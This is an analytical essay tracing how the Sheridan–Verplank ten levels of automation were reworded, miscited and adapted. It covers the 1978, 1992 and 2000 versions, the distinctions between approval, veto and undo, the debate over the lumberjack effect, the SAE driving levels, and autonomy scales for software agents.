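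A caption can avoid this by crediting the idea and the wording separately. *Discovering the Sweet Spot of Human-Computer Configurations* marks its table as adapted from the 2000 paper and credits Sheridan and Verplank with the first taxonomy. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a method for rating the risks of AI agents, also accurately describes a 1978 scale for undersea teleoperation that the 2000 paper later refined.

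### Dating a list by its words

Whatever the caption says, three places in a list usually reveal which version its author was working from.

| Where to look | 1978 table | 1992 wording | 2000 table |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Level 2 | The computer helps to work out the options | "action alternatives" | "decision/action alternatives" |
| Level 3 | The computer recommends one option | The computer narrows the options to a few | The computer narrows the options to a few |
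| Levels 8 and 9 | The computer does the whole job | "after execution" | No mention of execution |

Two reviews of unmanned vehicles, *Autonomy and Unmanned Vehicles* (MahmoudZadeh, Powers and Bairam Zadeh, 2020) and *Current Advancements on Autonomous Mission Planning and Management Systems* (Atyabi, MahmoudZadeh and Nefti-Meziani, 2020), print a reworded list under the name "Sheridan scale". In both lists, the computer narrows the choices at the third level, so neither can come directly from the 1978 table. Both also specify at the eighth and ninth levels that the computer reports after automatic execution, a detail missing from the 2000 table. They probably derive from the 1992 wording or a close variant, such as the list the air traffic control panel printed in 1997.

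MahmoudZadeh and colleagues nevertheless cite the 1978 report, at "pp. 8-17". This more likely means page 17 of chapter 8 than pages 8 through 17, since the ten levels are probably Table 8.2 and come near the end of the report. If so, they cite the right page, but for wording that Sheridan published years later. Writers can copy a precise page reference from another bibliography as easily as a vague one, so it's weak evidence that they opened the report.

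The two reviews also share authors and much of their text, so they count as a single case of rewording. Such overlap is probably common, and it makes a popular wording look better supported than it is.

### What the citation counts can show

In May 2017 Matthew Johnson, Jeffrey Bradshaw and Paul Feltovich counted 2,211 citations for the 2000 paper, three times as many as for the 1978 report, which puts the report at about 740. The paper had averaged about 130 citations a year over 17 years, compared with about 19 a year over 39 years for the report. Both totals are more than nine years old and will have grown.

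The counts can't show how many people read either document. Anyone who copies the 2000 table and cites only the report adds to the report's total without having used the report. Other mistakes make that total too low. *A Scoping Review of Mixed Initiative Visual Analytics in the Automation Renaissance* lists the 1978 conference paper and not the report. Another reference in circulation combines the report's title and laboratory with the conference paper's three authors. Du and colleagues spell Verplank's name "Verplanck" and date the types-and-levels paper to 2008. A database may fail to match entries like these to the right document.

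A citation also doesn't show that the citing work used the scale. Atyabi and colleagues describe four ways of measuring a vehicle's autonomy, including the ten levels, but apply only the other three to their example vehicles. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* describes the history of the ten levels but adopts a five-level framework by Feng and colleagues. Many citations of the 2000 paper may not concern the scale, since the paper's main contribution was the four types of automation.

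The counts are good evidence that the 2000 paper became the usual reference, but finding out which wording people know would require checking the tables they print.

### Why the later table won

The simplest explanation for why people printed words other than the report's is that the report was harder to obtain than the later versions. This can't be the whole explanation, because the report is now available online and the habit has continued, as in *HCHAC* (2025).

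It probably also mattered that Sheridan, one of the scale's inventors, was one of the 2000 paper's three authors. Readers could reasonably take its table as the current official version and would have had little reason to check it against the original. But Sheridan also put his name to the 1992 list and to the nine-level list of 2014, which corrects several of the faults in the 2000 table. His endorsement therefore doesn't explain why people chose the 2000 table over his other versions, though it can explain why they trusted it.

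The 1978 table was displaced partly because it was three pages long. All the full lists discussed here are short, and none reproduces its separate human and computer columns. But the 1992 list was as short as the 2000 table, so length also doesn't explain why the 2000 table was the one that replaced the 1978 table.

Unlike the 1992 book, the 2000 paper appeared in a well-known journal, *IEEE Transactions on Systems, Man, and Cybernetics*, and introduced a new model that gave people a second reason to cite it. Most likely, then, writers passed over the 1978 table because the later versions were shorter and the report was hard to obtain, and chose the 2000 paper over the book because of the journal and the four types in the new model. Comparing tables printed between 1992 and 2000 with later ones would test this.

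Engineers also wanted something like the list. Cummings (2014), in *Man versus Machine or Man + Machine?*, draws on more than a decade of trying to get engineers and computer scientists to consider people early in a design. She writes that engineers often want clear criteria, preferably quantitative ones, and that most have little or no training in how people interact with complex systems. She thinks that levels of automation, though imperfect, gave them a way to picture and discuss the available designs. A numbered list serves that purpose well, even for readers who know nothing about the undersea robots it was written for.

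### Wrong sources and misplaced ends

The mildest error is citing the wrong document. *A Scoping Review of Mixed Initiative Visual Analytics in the Automation Renaissance* appropriately cites the conference paper for early work on people and computers jointly controlling undersea robots, but also cites it for the idea that automation comes in levels, for which the report would be the right reference.

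Other works omit the 1978 report. Ziadeh and Knoche (2025) write in *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* that Parasuraman and colleagues "identified" ten degrees of AI task automation. Cummings credits her table to the 2000 paper and doesn't list the report among her references. She also presents the ten levels as a later expansion of a simpler framework, although the ten levels came first.

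Writers who lose track of the source can also lose track of its limits. Parasuraman and colleagues labelled their table for decision and action selection only, but Cummings writes that they extended the same ten levels to perception, cognition and action. Bilge Mutlu's *AI as Design Material*, a 2026 university lecture on interaction design, applies the levels this broadly. It rates Google Maps at level 8 or 9 for acquiring information because the app gathers satellite positions and traffic data by itself. Those levels fit poorly here because they concern whether the computer informs the human, which is the purpose of a map.

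Stretching the scale like this can even reverse it. Ziadeh and Knoche assign level 10 to an action that a system carries out after its users have decided on it. In the table they print, however, a level 10 computer "decides everything" and ignores the human. A computer that carries out a human's decision is at level 1 in the 1978 table.

They presumably meant that the action was carried out fully automatically, which is a sensible description of action implementation in the 2000 model but isn't what level 10 means. Mutlu's example of level 10, a car's anti-lock brakes, has a similar problem. The driver decides to brake, and the computer decides only when to release and reapply the pressure. Level 10 might fit that smaller decision, but not the decision to brake.

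### Merged levels, moved numbers and changed permission

The two reviews of unmanned vehicles keep all ten levels, as unnumbered bullets, but their rewording changes some of the meaning. In Atyabi and colleagues' version of the seventh level, the computer executes "commands" automatically and then informs the operator. The word "commands" suggests that the human has already decided what to do, whereas in the earlier versions the computer makes that decision.

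Vu, Haase and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Theory on Process Automation Effects*, credit the ten levels to the 2000 paper but number them from 0 to 10, which makes eleven. Level 0 is no automation, level 9 is full automation, and level 10 is a hypothetical level without any human interaction. Vu and colleagues may have been thinking of a scale that starts at 0, such as SAE International's levels of driving automation.

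Vu and colleagues describe only the ends of the range, so the positions of the middle levels are unclear. If every level moves down by one, approval becomes level 4 and veto becomes level 5. A computer that ignores the human is then at level 9, which leaves level 10 without a description.

Du and colleagues make a more serious change, because it affects who has to act. They write that at levels 4, 5 and 6 the automation suggests a course of action and carries it out only if the user approves. This is true only of level 5. At level 4 the computer doesn't carry anything out, and at level 6 it goes ahead unless the user objects, a veto that their description drops from the scale.

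Du and colleagues show the same confusion in describing their experiment, in which 32 people rode in a simulated automated car under four conditions. The car gave no explanation of its actions, explained them beforehand, explained them afterwards, or explained them and let the driver approve or disapprove. Du and colleagues say the car needs the driver's permission in the last condition, but in arguing for their hypothesis about it, they describe "a restricted veto time before automatic execution". A car that needs permission would not act if the driver stayed silent, but one that allows a veto would.

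Trust was higher when explanations came before the car acted than when they came afterwards, and this main result holds whatever the driver's silence meant. A finding about letting drivers approve or disapprove is harder to apply, because a manufacturer would need to know which of the two designs the finding supports.

### Stopping an action and reversing it

Mutlu explains the boundary between levels 5 and 6 correctly, but illustrates level 6 with autocorrect, which changes the user's text and then gives the user a short time to undo the change.

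A veto at level 6 prevents an action, whereas an undo reverses one already taken, as far as it can be reversed. Autocorrect as the lecture describes it is at level 7, with an undo button added, because it acts and then shows the user what it did. A keyboard that showed its correction first, and made the change only if the user kept typing, would be at level 6.

No version of the scale has a level for undo. *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (2026) explains why adding one would be hard. Requiring human approval is a choice about how to divide control, but whether anyone can undo an action depends on the action itself, what the software tool does and how difficult it is to roll back. A designer can add a veto to almost any action by making the computer wait, but can't reverse the effect of a message that someone has already read.

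A little algebra shows when each is preferable. Let *q* be the probability that the computer's action is wrong, and *p* the probability that the human notices in time. A wrong action that stands does harm *H*, and one that the human reverses still does harm *R*. Waiting for a possible veto costs *D* every time, including when the action is right. The expected costs are then

veto: *D* + *q*(1 − *p*)*H*

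undo: *q*(1 − *p*)*H* + *qpR*

Undo is better when *qpR* is less than *D*. This is nearly always true for autocorrect, because fixing a word leaves almost no harm, while a pause after every word would make typing unbearable. If the action is irreversible, *R* equals *H*, and the harm is *qH* with or without the undo button.

The comparison is probably unfair to the undo option because it assumes that people notice mistakes equally often with a veto or an undo. Users can be given more time to undo an action without delaying it, whereas a longer veto period delays every action. A user can correct a record the next day, when the mistake may be easier to see, but a mistake can do more harm the longer it stands.

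Mutlu's lecture also lists reversibility separately, as one of four factors for choosing a level, on the grounds that a system can have more freedom when its actions are easy to undo. This is good advice, but it makes sense only if the definition of level 6 doesn't already include undo.

*Designing Automation Boundaries for Trustworthy Smart Medication Support* (2026) distinguishes between the arrangements by comparing three versions of a system that recognises a user's medication and logs it. One requires confirmation, the second acts automatically and offers an undo, and the third is fully automatic. All three use the same recognition process and layout. The undo suits a log because a user who reverses a wrong entry soon enough has a correct record again. It would be much less useful in a machine that dispensed the pills, because swallowing a pill can't be undone.

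A third possibility is to interrupt an action already under way. MahmoudZadeh and colleagues assign level 6 to a planning tool for unmanned aircraft in which operators monitor an automatically generated plan and can interrupt it in an emergency. If the operators can stop the plan only after it starts, this isn't a veto either, because part of the plan has already been carried out. The 1978 table had no "stop" operation, so its levels don't separate a plan that an operator can halt from one that must run to its end.

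### Adapting the scale on purpose

Changing the scale isn't always a mistake. The original footnote allowed for other variations, and many tasks need fewer than ten levels. A change is an adaptation rather than an error when the people who make it present the new levels as their own, so that nobody mistakes their level 4 for Sheridan and Verplank's.

*An Autonomy Aware Metamodel for Human AI Collaboration in Software Engineering* (2026) defines five levels of its own, AL0 to AL4, and clearly relates each one to an approximate range on the scale it credits to Sheridan and Verplank. Its numbering starts at zero, like the one Vu and colleagues give, but the prefix "AL" signals that the numbers are not equivalent. However, any range that included both level 5 and level 6 would hide the difference between approval and veto.

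*You Shall Not Pass!* (2026), a study of how much autonomy software developers will accept from AI, uses a five-level scale that preserves this difference. The scale lists what the developer and the AI do in separate columns, much as the 1978 table did. At the fourth level, "Monitored", the AI decides and acts by default, but the developer can veto it. At the fifth level, the developer's column is empty.

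The study uses a single scale, rather than one for each type of automation, to compare very different programming tasks. The drawback is that a task gets only one level even if the AI can gather information freely but needs permission to act. That seems a reasonable compromise for a study of what developers will accept. The scale would be less useful to someone building the tool, who has to decide what happens at each step.

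### One message at three levels

Suppose a program drafts replies to customers and shows each draft on an employee's screen with a "Stop" button. If the employee doesn't press the button within ten seconds, the program sends the reply. The three versions below put this program at three different levels.

| Version | Level of the program | What that number means in the 2000 table |
| --- | --- | --- |
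| The 2000 table | 6 | The computer acts unless the human vetoes |
| Vu and colleagues, if every level moves down by one | 5 | The computer acts only if the human approves |
| Du and colleagues | 7 or higher, since levels 4 to 6 all need approval | At level 7, the computer acts and then informs the human |

This matters when someone writes a rule using the numbers. Suppose a company's managers want every message to a customer to wait for an employee's approval, so they follow the 2000 table and allow only software at level 5 or below. A program at the table's level 6, which sends each message unless an employee vetoes it in time, would pass if its supplier numbered the levels from 0 and truthfully called it level 5. Customers could then get messages that nobody had read if the employee was away from the desk.

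The merged version causes a different mistake. A manager who learned from it that level 6 needs approval might raise the limit to 6, thinking this was still safe. A supplier using the 2000 table would then be right to offer the same program. In both cases everyone has followed the rule, and the error is assuming that the other party uses the same list.

The 1978 and 2000 tables might classify this program differently. Ten seconds is certainly a "restricted time", as in the 2000 table, but it may not be "plenty of time", as in the 1978 table. Someone who reads four words a second can read 40 words in ten seconds, with no time left to decide. That might be enough for a short confirmation, but a 300-word reply to a complaint would take 75 seconds to read, so the employee could stop it but wouldn't have time to judge whether to.

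The button's label can add to the confusion. Mail programs often call this kind of delay "undo send", although the message hasn't left yet and the user is vetoing it. Someone who relied on the label would group the feature with autocorrect. With a real undo, the program would send the message immediately and then request that the recipient's server delete it, which would protect the user much less.

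The simplest remedy is to put the rule in words. "The program may not send a message until an employee approves it" means the same thing to people who have learned different versions of the scale.

### Five levels in use out of ten

The visual analytics review uses the 2000 table to rate software whose makers call it "mixed-initiative", meaning that the person and the computer can both take the lead. A search of journals and conferences for the term found 92 records, of which 36 described suitable systems. Two authors rated each system and then settled their disagreements.

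The systems fell into five of the ten levels:

| Level | What the review observed |
| --- | --- |
| 2 | An early planning tool that offers every available search method and shows the whole set of possible solutions |
| 3 | About half of the systems, which offer a few options |
| 4 | A module that recommends one change to a chart as the next step |
| 5 | A tool that merges or splits sets of documents once the user accepts |
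| 7 | A tool that designs a complete chart and presents it to the user |

The figure for level 3 is approximate because the review gives it as 20 of the 36 systems in one place and 18 in another. The review also describes it as "more than half", which is true only of 20. Either way, the most common level in the sample is one that the 1978 table lacked.

The review attributes the low levels partly to a preference for keeping analysts in control and partly to a lack of capable AI when the tools were built. The way the tools were selected must also have contributed. A tool that offered no assistance, or one that ignored its user, would hardly be described as mixed-initiative, so levels 1 and 10 had little chance of appearing. The sample therefore can't show how common the levels are in software generally.

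The missing veto is more interesting, because a mixed-initiative tool could easily have one. The document-sorting tool comes close by giving the user some time to accept or decline each suggestion, but it acts only if the user clicks "accept". Perhaps designers saw little need for vetoes because charts and document groups are easy to change back. In at least two of the systems, the computer acts by itself and the user then either approves the result before continuing or undoes it. Level 7, the closest level in the 2000 table, includes the computer's report after it acts but not the user's check.

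## From description to design ladder: the objections and the replies

In 2000, the year the best-known version of the table appeared, Sheridan remarked that people had taken the published levels more seriously than expected. In 2018 he wrote more bluntly that the levels had never been "a prescription for designing automation". *Unsafe At Any Level* (Canellas and Haga, 2020) quotes this in an argument about automated cars. Sheridan also doubted that dividing work between people and machines could become a science, and expected the design of large systems to remain mostly a matter of "experience, art, and iterative trial and error". EE World's *Researchers challenge the levels of automation framework in automated vehicles* includes this prediction.

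The 1978 table contains no advice to aim for level 10, and Sheridan and Verplank wanted modest computer aids for undersea work. It's easy to see why readers found such advice anyway, since the numbers go up, the later tables label the ends "low" and "high", and the 2000 table has level 10 at the top.

Some people did try to use the levels for planning. In 2012 a report for the US Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, called levels of autonomy attractive but "unproductive" as the scientific basis for a development roadmap. Shneiderman, who quotes the report in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*, also reads the scale as a ladder. He writes that the goal of computer autonomy was central to the 1978 levels, and that full automation remained the underlying message when the 2000 paper added its four types. He is wrong about what the authors wanted, since the air traffic control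 panel behind the 2000 model would have stopped at level 4 for most risky decisions. But his reading is good evidence of how people understood the list, especially since he admits that his own textbook repeated the one-dimensional view.

### The 2018 exchange

Sheridan's 2018 statement was part of a debate in the *Journal of Cognitive Engineering and Decision Making*. David Kaber, who had developed another automation scale with Mica Endsley, wrote the opening paper, and other researchers replied. Kaber acknowledged that experiments on levels of automation had produced inconsistent results. He also listed conceptual criticisms, including that the levels don't identify who is responsible for the outcome.

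His remedy was to add to each level a description of its effects on people's performance, workload and situation awareness (their current understanding of what the system is doing), both in normal operation and when something goes wrong. He tried this on the driving levels and proposed that at level 3 the human should do more of the navigation and monitoring than the existing definition required.

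Two of Kaber's reasons for keeping the levels-of-automation approach are that its models are handy and that designers shouldn't lose them before something better exists. In *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, Jamieson and Skraaning reply that a model that predicts badly isn't handy, and that waiting for a replacement discourages people from looking for one. The first reply is convincing if designers use the levels to predict performance, but less so if they only want names for the arrangements they are considering.

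Wickens thought simplifying some parts of the model and elaborating others could address Kaber's concerns. Endsley also found the levels useful, but wanted a broader model with level as one variable among several. Cummings saw no use for the levels in design beyond classifying systems. This is compatible with her 2014 view that they helped engineers picture the available designs.

Kaber (2019), in *Some recent advances in human-automation interaction design methods and future research directions*, arranged several of these proposals in a sequence. A designer would first use levels to identify feasible divisions of work, then use other methods for the details, the prototypes and the system in operation. Using levels this way is much less ambitious than using them to predict how people will perform, and even a rough list could be enough.

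### The human's work and mutual dependence

Johnson, Bradshaw and Feltovich object that a list of levels concentrates on what the machine does and hides how the machine and the human depend on each other. By 2018 Johnson and colleagues had a replacement, "co-active design". According to Kaber, it defines automation through its interaction with people and uses an analysis of their interdependence to decide what to automate. In the same issue, Neelam Naikar made the related point that a level describes who does what, but a designer also needs to know who *can* do what, so that one party can step in for the other.

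Canellas and Haga illustrate the problem with a two-person team in which only your teammate has the instructions. If your teammate becomes unable to continue, you will have to finish the job immediately and without warning. If the team fails, it is entirely your fault. Describing this arrangement as "the teammate does the job until unable to" would be accurate but would leave out everything that makes it bad.

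This objection is largely right about the short lists. The 1978 table answers part of it, because its human column and arrows showed which of the computer's steps followed from a human step. At level 6, for example, a designer could see that the operator had requests to make and a selection to judge. But the columns had no entry for watching the machine, noticing a mistake or staying ready to take over. The table also showed dependence only between the steps of a single decision.

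Restoring a human column wouldn't be enough. The driving standard's definition of level 2 already lists the driver's duties at length. The driver does whatever part of the driving the system doesn't, supervises the system, intervenes when necessary, decides when to switch it on and off, and takes over immediately when required. Canellas and Haga still call this leftover allocation, meaning that engineers automate what they can and assume that a person will do the rest. Researchers have known since the 1950s that people can't keep up monitoring for long, so nobody can reliably supervise the system as the definition requires.

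Endsley's broader model addresses some of these objections. The slides *Situation awareness and the future of automation* treat the level of automation as one of several choices. The designer also decides which functions to automate and when, and the level for a task can shift as needs change. Such shifts would help with the takeoff that Inagaki analysed, in which the best arrangement changes within seconds.

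The critics disagree on what should replace the list. Johnson and colleagues want designers to think about teamwork, but Shneiderman rejects the idea that computers are teammates and wants them to be tools that people control. The 1978 table fits both views, because its human column describes someone supervising a subordinate and someone operating a tool equally well.

### Degree of automation and the lumberjack effect

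The next objection is about prediction. Most of the evidence concerns a measure called degree of automation, which combines the four types of automation in the 2000 model with the levels within each type. A system has a higher degree of automation if it has a higher level within the same type or automates a later type, such as choosing an action instead of only analysing information.

This definition ranks some pairs of systems but not others. A conflict aid that predicts flight paths and recommends a clearance has a higher degree of automation than one that only predicts them. But the definition doesn't rank an aid with advanced prediction and no advice against one that predicts crudely and recommends clearances, because the first has the higher level and the second has the later type.

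Wickens and colleagues call their main prediction the lumberjack effect, after the saying that the higher the trees are, the harder they fall. They predict that with more automation, people and machines will perform better together and people will have less to do while the automation works. But when it fails, people will perform worse than they would with less automation, because they have lost track of what was happening.

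A 2014 meta-analysis led by Linda Onnasch, with Wickens among its authors, tested this on 18 experiments. Many of the original papers didn't report effect sizes, so the team worked with rankings. Within each experiment they ranked the designs by degree of automation and by each result, and then calculated Kendall's tau, a measure of how well two rankings agree. Without ties, it is

τ = (*C* − *D*)/(*C* + *D*),

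where *C* is the number of pairs of designs that both rankings put in the same order, and *D* is the number that they put in opposite orders. If performance is lowest with the least automated of three designs but highest with the middle one, two pairs agree and one disagrees, so τ = 1/3.

| Result | Experiments | Average τ |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Performance on the automated task while the automation works | 16 | +0.51 |
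| Performance on that task after the automation fails | 9 | −0.34 |
| Workload as people report it | 12 | −0.24 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |

All four averages have the predicted sign. Three are statistically significant, and the fourth, for workload, narrowly misses. The averages show how consistently a result rises or falls with the degree of automation, but not by how much. An experiment with two designs has only one pair, so any significant difference scores +1 or −1, however small. Differences that aren't significant count as ties, so an experiment too small to detect an effect scores 0 even if the effect exists.

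The trade-off looked sharper in six experiments that compared automation for analysing information with automation for choosing or carrying out an action. In these experiments, the average was +0.68 for routine performance and −0.90 after a failure. Onnasch's team concluded that people should stay involved in choosing and carrying out actions if they may have to take over. This conclusion is plausible, but the −0.90 appears to come from only two of the six experiments, and the team made the comparison after seeing the main results.

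For the ten-level scale, this evidence bears mainly on whether the human still chooses, and reveals little about the difference between approval and veto. *Teammates Instead of Tools* tested the two separately in an experiment where people worked with software agents to identify targets. People identified a larger share correctly both when the agents needed their consent and when the agents acted subject to their veto than when they worked manually. Comparing each arrangement with manual work doesn't show which of the two a designer should choose.

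### Prediction in realistic control rooms

Jamieson and Skraaning doubt that the lumberjack effect holds for skilled people doing complicated work. Only four of the 18 experiments used participants who weren't students. Routine performance rose with the degree of automation in one of those four and fell in another, while the other two found no effect. The three that measured situation awareness found no effect on it.

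That is much weaker support than the overall averages suggest, although it isn't strong evidence against the effect either. One of the four experiments had six participants, and another had three in each condition. Studies that small often score 0 under a method that counts every nonsignificant difference as a tie.

#### Four nuclear simulator studies

In *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling*, Jamieson and Skraaning (2018) present more evidence from nuclear simulators, describing four studies that they reanalysed. In one, from 2009, automation took a simulated plant from a cold start to half power and called on the operators when something failed. The operators weren't used to automation that ran the whole plant, so the researchers expected them to lose track of it. Experts examined 17 probable cases found in a search of the data. The researchers concluded that the expected loss of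 performance was absent.

Another study, from 1998, used six realistic scenarios that experts had sorted by level of automation. Jamieson and Skraaning tried to confirm the sorting from the plant's records. They counted the actions of the automatic controllers, protections and programs, then subtracted the occasions when operators did that work by hand. They tried durations as well as counts. Almost any scenario could get almost any level, depending on the formula. They began to suspect that a level of automation was an abstraction with no basis in reality.

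The other two studies tested computerised operating procedures. In the first, people worked more efficiently with automated procedures when nothing went wrong, but the level of automation had no effect on their performance after a failure, their situation awareness or their workload. This study is a weak test of the objection about skilled people because one slide describes the participants as mostly engineers rather than licensed operators, another lists them as licensed operators, and nobody had to use the computerised procedures.

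#### The disputed experiment

The dispute came to centre on the second procedures experiment, in which licensed crews carried out realistic procedures in a full nuclear plant simulator. Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, report that the crews' situation awareness improved with more automation, the opposite of the prediction. They also report that the expected effects on workload and on performance after a failure didn't appear.

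Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, replied that the experiment couldn't test the effect, for five reasons:

- The failure was a valve that didn't close. The computerised procedures, whose degree of automation varied, kept working.
- The awareness measure had operators rate how important various plant readings were. An operator can know that a valve's position matters without knowing whether the valve is open.
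- The operators' own ratings did fit the prediction, since they reported more trouble staying in the loop with more automation.
- There were only eight crews, perhaps too few to show a difference.
- The experiment had no measure of routine performance to compare with performance after a failure.

The second and fourth points are the most damaging. The improvement in awareness was the most striking result, and it depends on a measure that may reflect general knowledge of the plant. The missing effects could easily exist but be too small to detect with eight crews. The first point is weaker as a defence of the model's usefulness, because real automation often runs into problems when the equipment or sensors it depends on fail. A designer would want to know what happens then, even if the lumberjack effect concerns something else.

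The fifth point is also inconsistent with Jamieson and Skraaning's 2018 article, where they entered a zero under routine performance for what appears to be the same experiment. If the experiment didn't measure routine performance, that zero shouldn't have counted against the prediction.

Wickens and colleagues accept that few experiments had tested professionals in realistic settings, and they leave open how far the effect applies there. That seems right, because the experiment is too weak to refute the effect, and a meta-analysis of mostly experiments on students can't show that it holds in a control room.

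#### A newer test with students

A later experiment fits the prediction, though its participants were again students. In *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation*, Griffiths, Bowden and colleagues (2025) gave 204 students a simulated air traffic control task. Half had an aid that highlighted every pair of aircraft at the same altitude on converging paths, including pairs that would pass safely. The other half had automation that resolved conflicts itself by sending one aircraft higher, and logged each change. Each version handled 24 of the 30 conflicts and missed the other six.

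Students with the highlighting aid were faster to resolve the conflicts the automation missed. This isn't surprising, since they had been judging conflicts throughout the task, while the others had mostly left that to the computer. Whichever aid they had, students resolved fewer of the missed conflicts when their workload was above their own average.

On the ten-level scale, the more automated version is at level 7 because it acts and then reports. The other belongs to information analysis and suggests no action, so the comparison skips levels 4, 5 and 6, where a designer worried about recovery from failures would most want guidance. A different remedy, from NASA slides, is to keep the high degree of automation and make its workings easier to see. If that works, the level matters less than what the display shows, which the ten levels barely cover.

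#### Which version of the scale this affects

Insofar as these objections concern predictions, they do not apply to the 1978 table. Neither the table nor the short lists make claims about workload or recovery from failures. The predictions came from models that later researchers built on the short lists. Jamieson and Skraaning blur this distinction when they complain of 65 years of imprecise predictions, because they count from the Fitts list of 1951, and the ten levels were only 40 years old in 2018.

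The difficulty of assigning levels is a problem for the scale. Jamieson and Skraaning cite a US government working group which found that several airlines had begun with a policy of rigid, ranked levels of cockpit automation. Pilots could combine the autopilot, the automatic throttle and other features in ways that had no single order, so the airlines dropped the levels and let pilots choose a suitable combination. At a 2014 workshop on automated oil drilling, a speaker described the 1978 levels and another scale, then asked whether anyone had found the concept useful, and nobody said yes.

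The room's silence is weak evidence, but it is consistent with what the airlines found. In both cases, people were trying to assign one level to a whole system that makes many decisions. The title of the 1978 table ruled this out by limiting the table to a single elemental decisive step, but the short lists dropped that limit.

While designing for highly automated nuclear plants, Jamieson and Skraaning met some questions that no version of the scale can answer. These included whether operators should deal with many separate automated agents or with one that represents them all, and whether one crew member should talk to an agent privately or everyone should hear. Neither question arises in the 1978 table, which has only one human and one computer.

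### Human control and automation as opposites

In *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*, Shneiderman objects that a single line from human control to computer automation makes people think that more of one must mean less of the other. He separates them into two dimensions and recommends aiming for a high level of both. He points out that people who use cameras or elevators appreciate the automation but see themselves as in control.

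His other combinations are also useful. Airbags and pacemakers have high automation and little human control because they must act too quickly for anyone to intervene. Playing the piano involves high human control and little automation, which is what a pianist wants. He thinks both automation and human control can be excessive, and gives the Boeing 737 MAX as an example of excessive automation. Its flight control software, MCAS, relied on a single sensor, the manual didn't mention the software, and pilots weren't trained to override it.

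Whether the objection applies to the ten levels depends on the size of the task. For a single decision, some of the trade-off is unavoidable, because no design can give both the operator and the computer the final say on the same action. If the computer may grip the canister without approval, for example, the operator can no longer prevent the grasp by doing nothing.

Shneiderman is right about whole machines. A photographer chooses the subject and the moment, while the camera sets the focus. Automating the focus takes one small decision from the photographer and may make the important ones easier. A single level for the whole camera would hide this, but the 1978 table, used as its title describes, would give each decision its own level.

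Even for a single decision, more automation on the 1978 scale doesn't always mean less human control. From level 4 to level 5, the computer takes over carrying out the action, but the operator can still prevent it. The scale also omits some kinds of control. Adding a stop button to the seabed arm, for example, would give the operator more control at level 7 without changing the level. On this point, the objection applies to the original scale as well as to the short lists. It applies most strongly to the later level 10, where the computer ignores the human, something the 1978 wording didn't require.

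MCAS shows another gap in the scale. At level 8 the computer reports only if the human asks, but a pilot who has never heard of a system won't know to ask about it.

Shneiderman's two dimensions also have a weakness, because they run from low to high without defined steps. Two designers could easily disagree about how much control a camera gives its user. The ten levels are narrower, but they distinguish a machine that needs permission to act from one that acts unless someone objects.

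### The six driving levels

The best-known relative of the ten-level scale is the set of driving levels in SAE International's standard J3016. The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration adopted these levels as its categories for automated vehicles.

| Level | What the car does | What the person does |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0, no driving automation | May give warnings | Drives |
| 1, driver assistance | Steers or controls speed | Does the rest and supervises |
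| 2, partial | Steers and controls speed | Watches the road and intervenes when necessary |
| 3, conditional | Does all the driving under certain conditions | Takes over when the car requests it |
| 4, high | Does all the driving in certain areas and weather | Doesn't have to drive within those limits |
| 5, full | Does all the driving wherever a human could | Doesn't have to drive |

Like the ten levels, the driving automation levels form one numbered sequence in which each step changes something different. At level 2 the car takes on a second control task, and at level 3 it also takes over watching the road. At level 4 it no longer depends on a person to take over, a dependence that Inagaki and Sheridan criticised at level 3. Level 5 removes the limits on where and when the car can drive itself.

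SAE, much like Sheridan, describes its levels as a classification and not a specification. According to Canellas and Haga, the standard's levels are "assigned, rather than measured", and reflect what the manufacturer intends a feature to do. A level 3 label is therefore not evidence that the car does the job well.

The driving levels have no steps for approval and veto. Suppose two level 2 cars can change lanes automatically. One waits for the driver to tap a lever, and the other changes lanes unless the driver cancels within five seconds. For that decision, the first car is at level 5 of the ten-level scale and the second is at level 6, but both are at driving level 2. A driver who switches between them could make a serious mistake by doing nothing.

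Jamieson and Skraaning point out that the standard also leaves out automatic emergency braking and lane-keeping assistance. A car that can brake hard without the driver's approval may therefore be at level 0. That is sensible for classifying who does the driving over a whole trip, but it makes the level a poor guide to what the car may do on its own.

Sheridan gave the regulator's categories as an example of levels that don't suit their context. Canellas and Haga go further and blame the levels, along with the vehicle designs, for deaths such as that of Walter Huang, whose Tesla hit a highway barrier in California in March 2018. Tesla said the crash could only have happened if Huang wasn't paying attention. Canellas and Haga reply that decades of research had shown that people supervising automation would stop paying attention, so the crash was foreseeable and the design was at fault.

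They make a strong case against the design but a weaker one against the levels. Level 2 describes an arrangement that engineers could have built without any standard. Numbering it may have made it look like a respectable stage on the way to level 5. The regulator could have adopted the categories without allowing everything they describe.

### Levels for software agents

Software agents, programs that carry out tasks by taking a series of actions, have prompted new scales of numbered levels, which differ in whether they separate approval from veto. Among the scales for software development, *You Shall Not Pass!* gives veto its own level, while the *Autonomy Aware Metamodel* uses broad ranges that may or may not separate the two.

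The 2025 framework by Feng and colleagues, which the TrustX method for rating agents adopts, defines its five levels by the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. It has no separate role for a user who can veto an action, as it does for one who approves it, so an agent that sends a message unless its user objects within a minute would have to go under one of the neighbouring roles.

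Agents also raise the same problem the airlines had. An agent repairing a program may read 50 files, edit three, run some tests and delete a folder. Requiring approval for every file it reads would make it useless, while letting it delete the folder unless someone objects could be reckless. One level can't fit all of these actions, so each kind of action needs its own rule. The 1978 levels of approval, veto and notification would be a good vocabulary for those rules.
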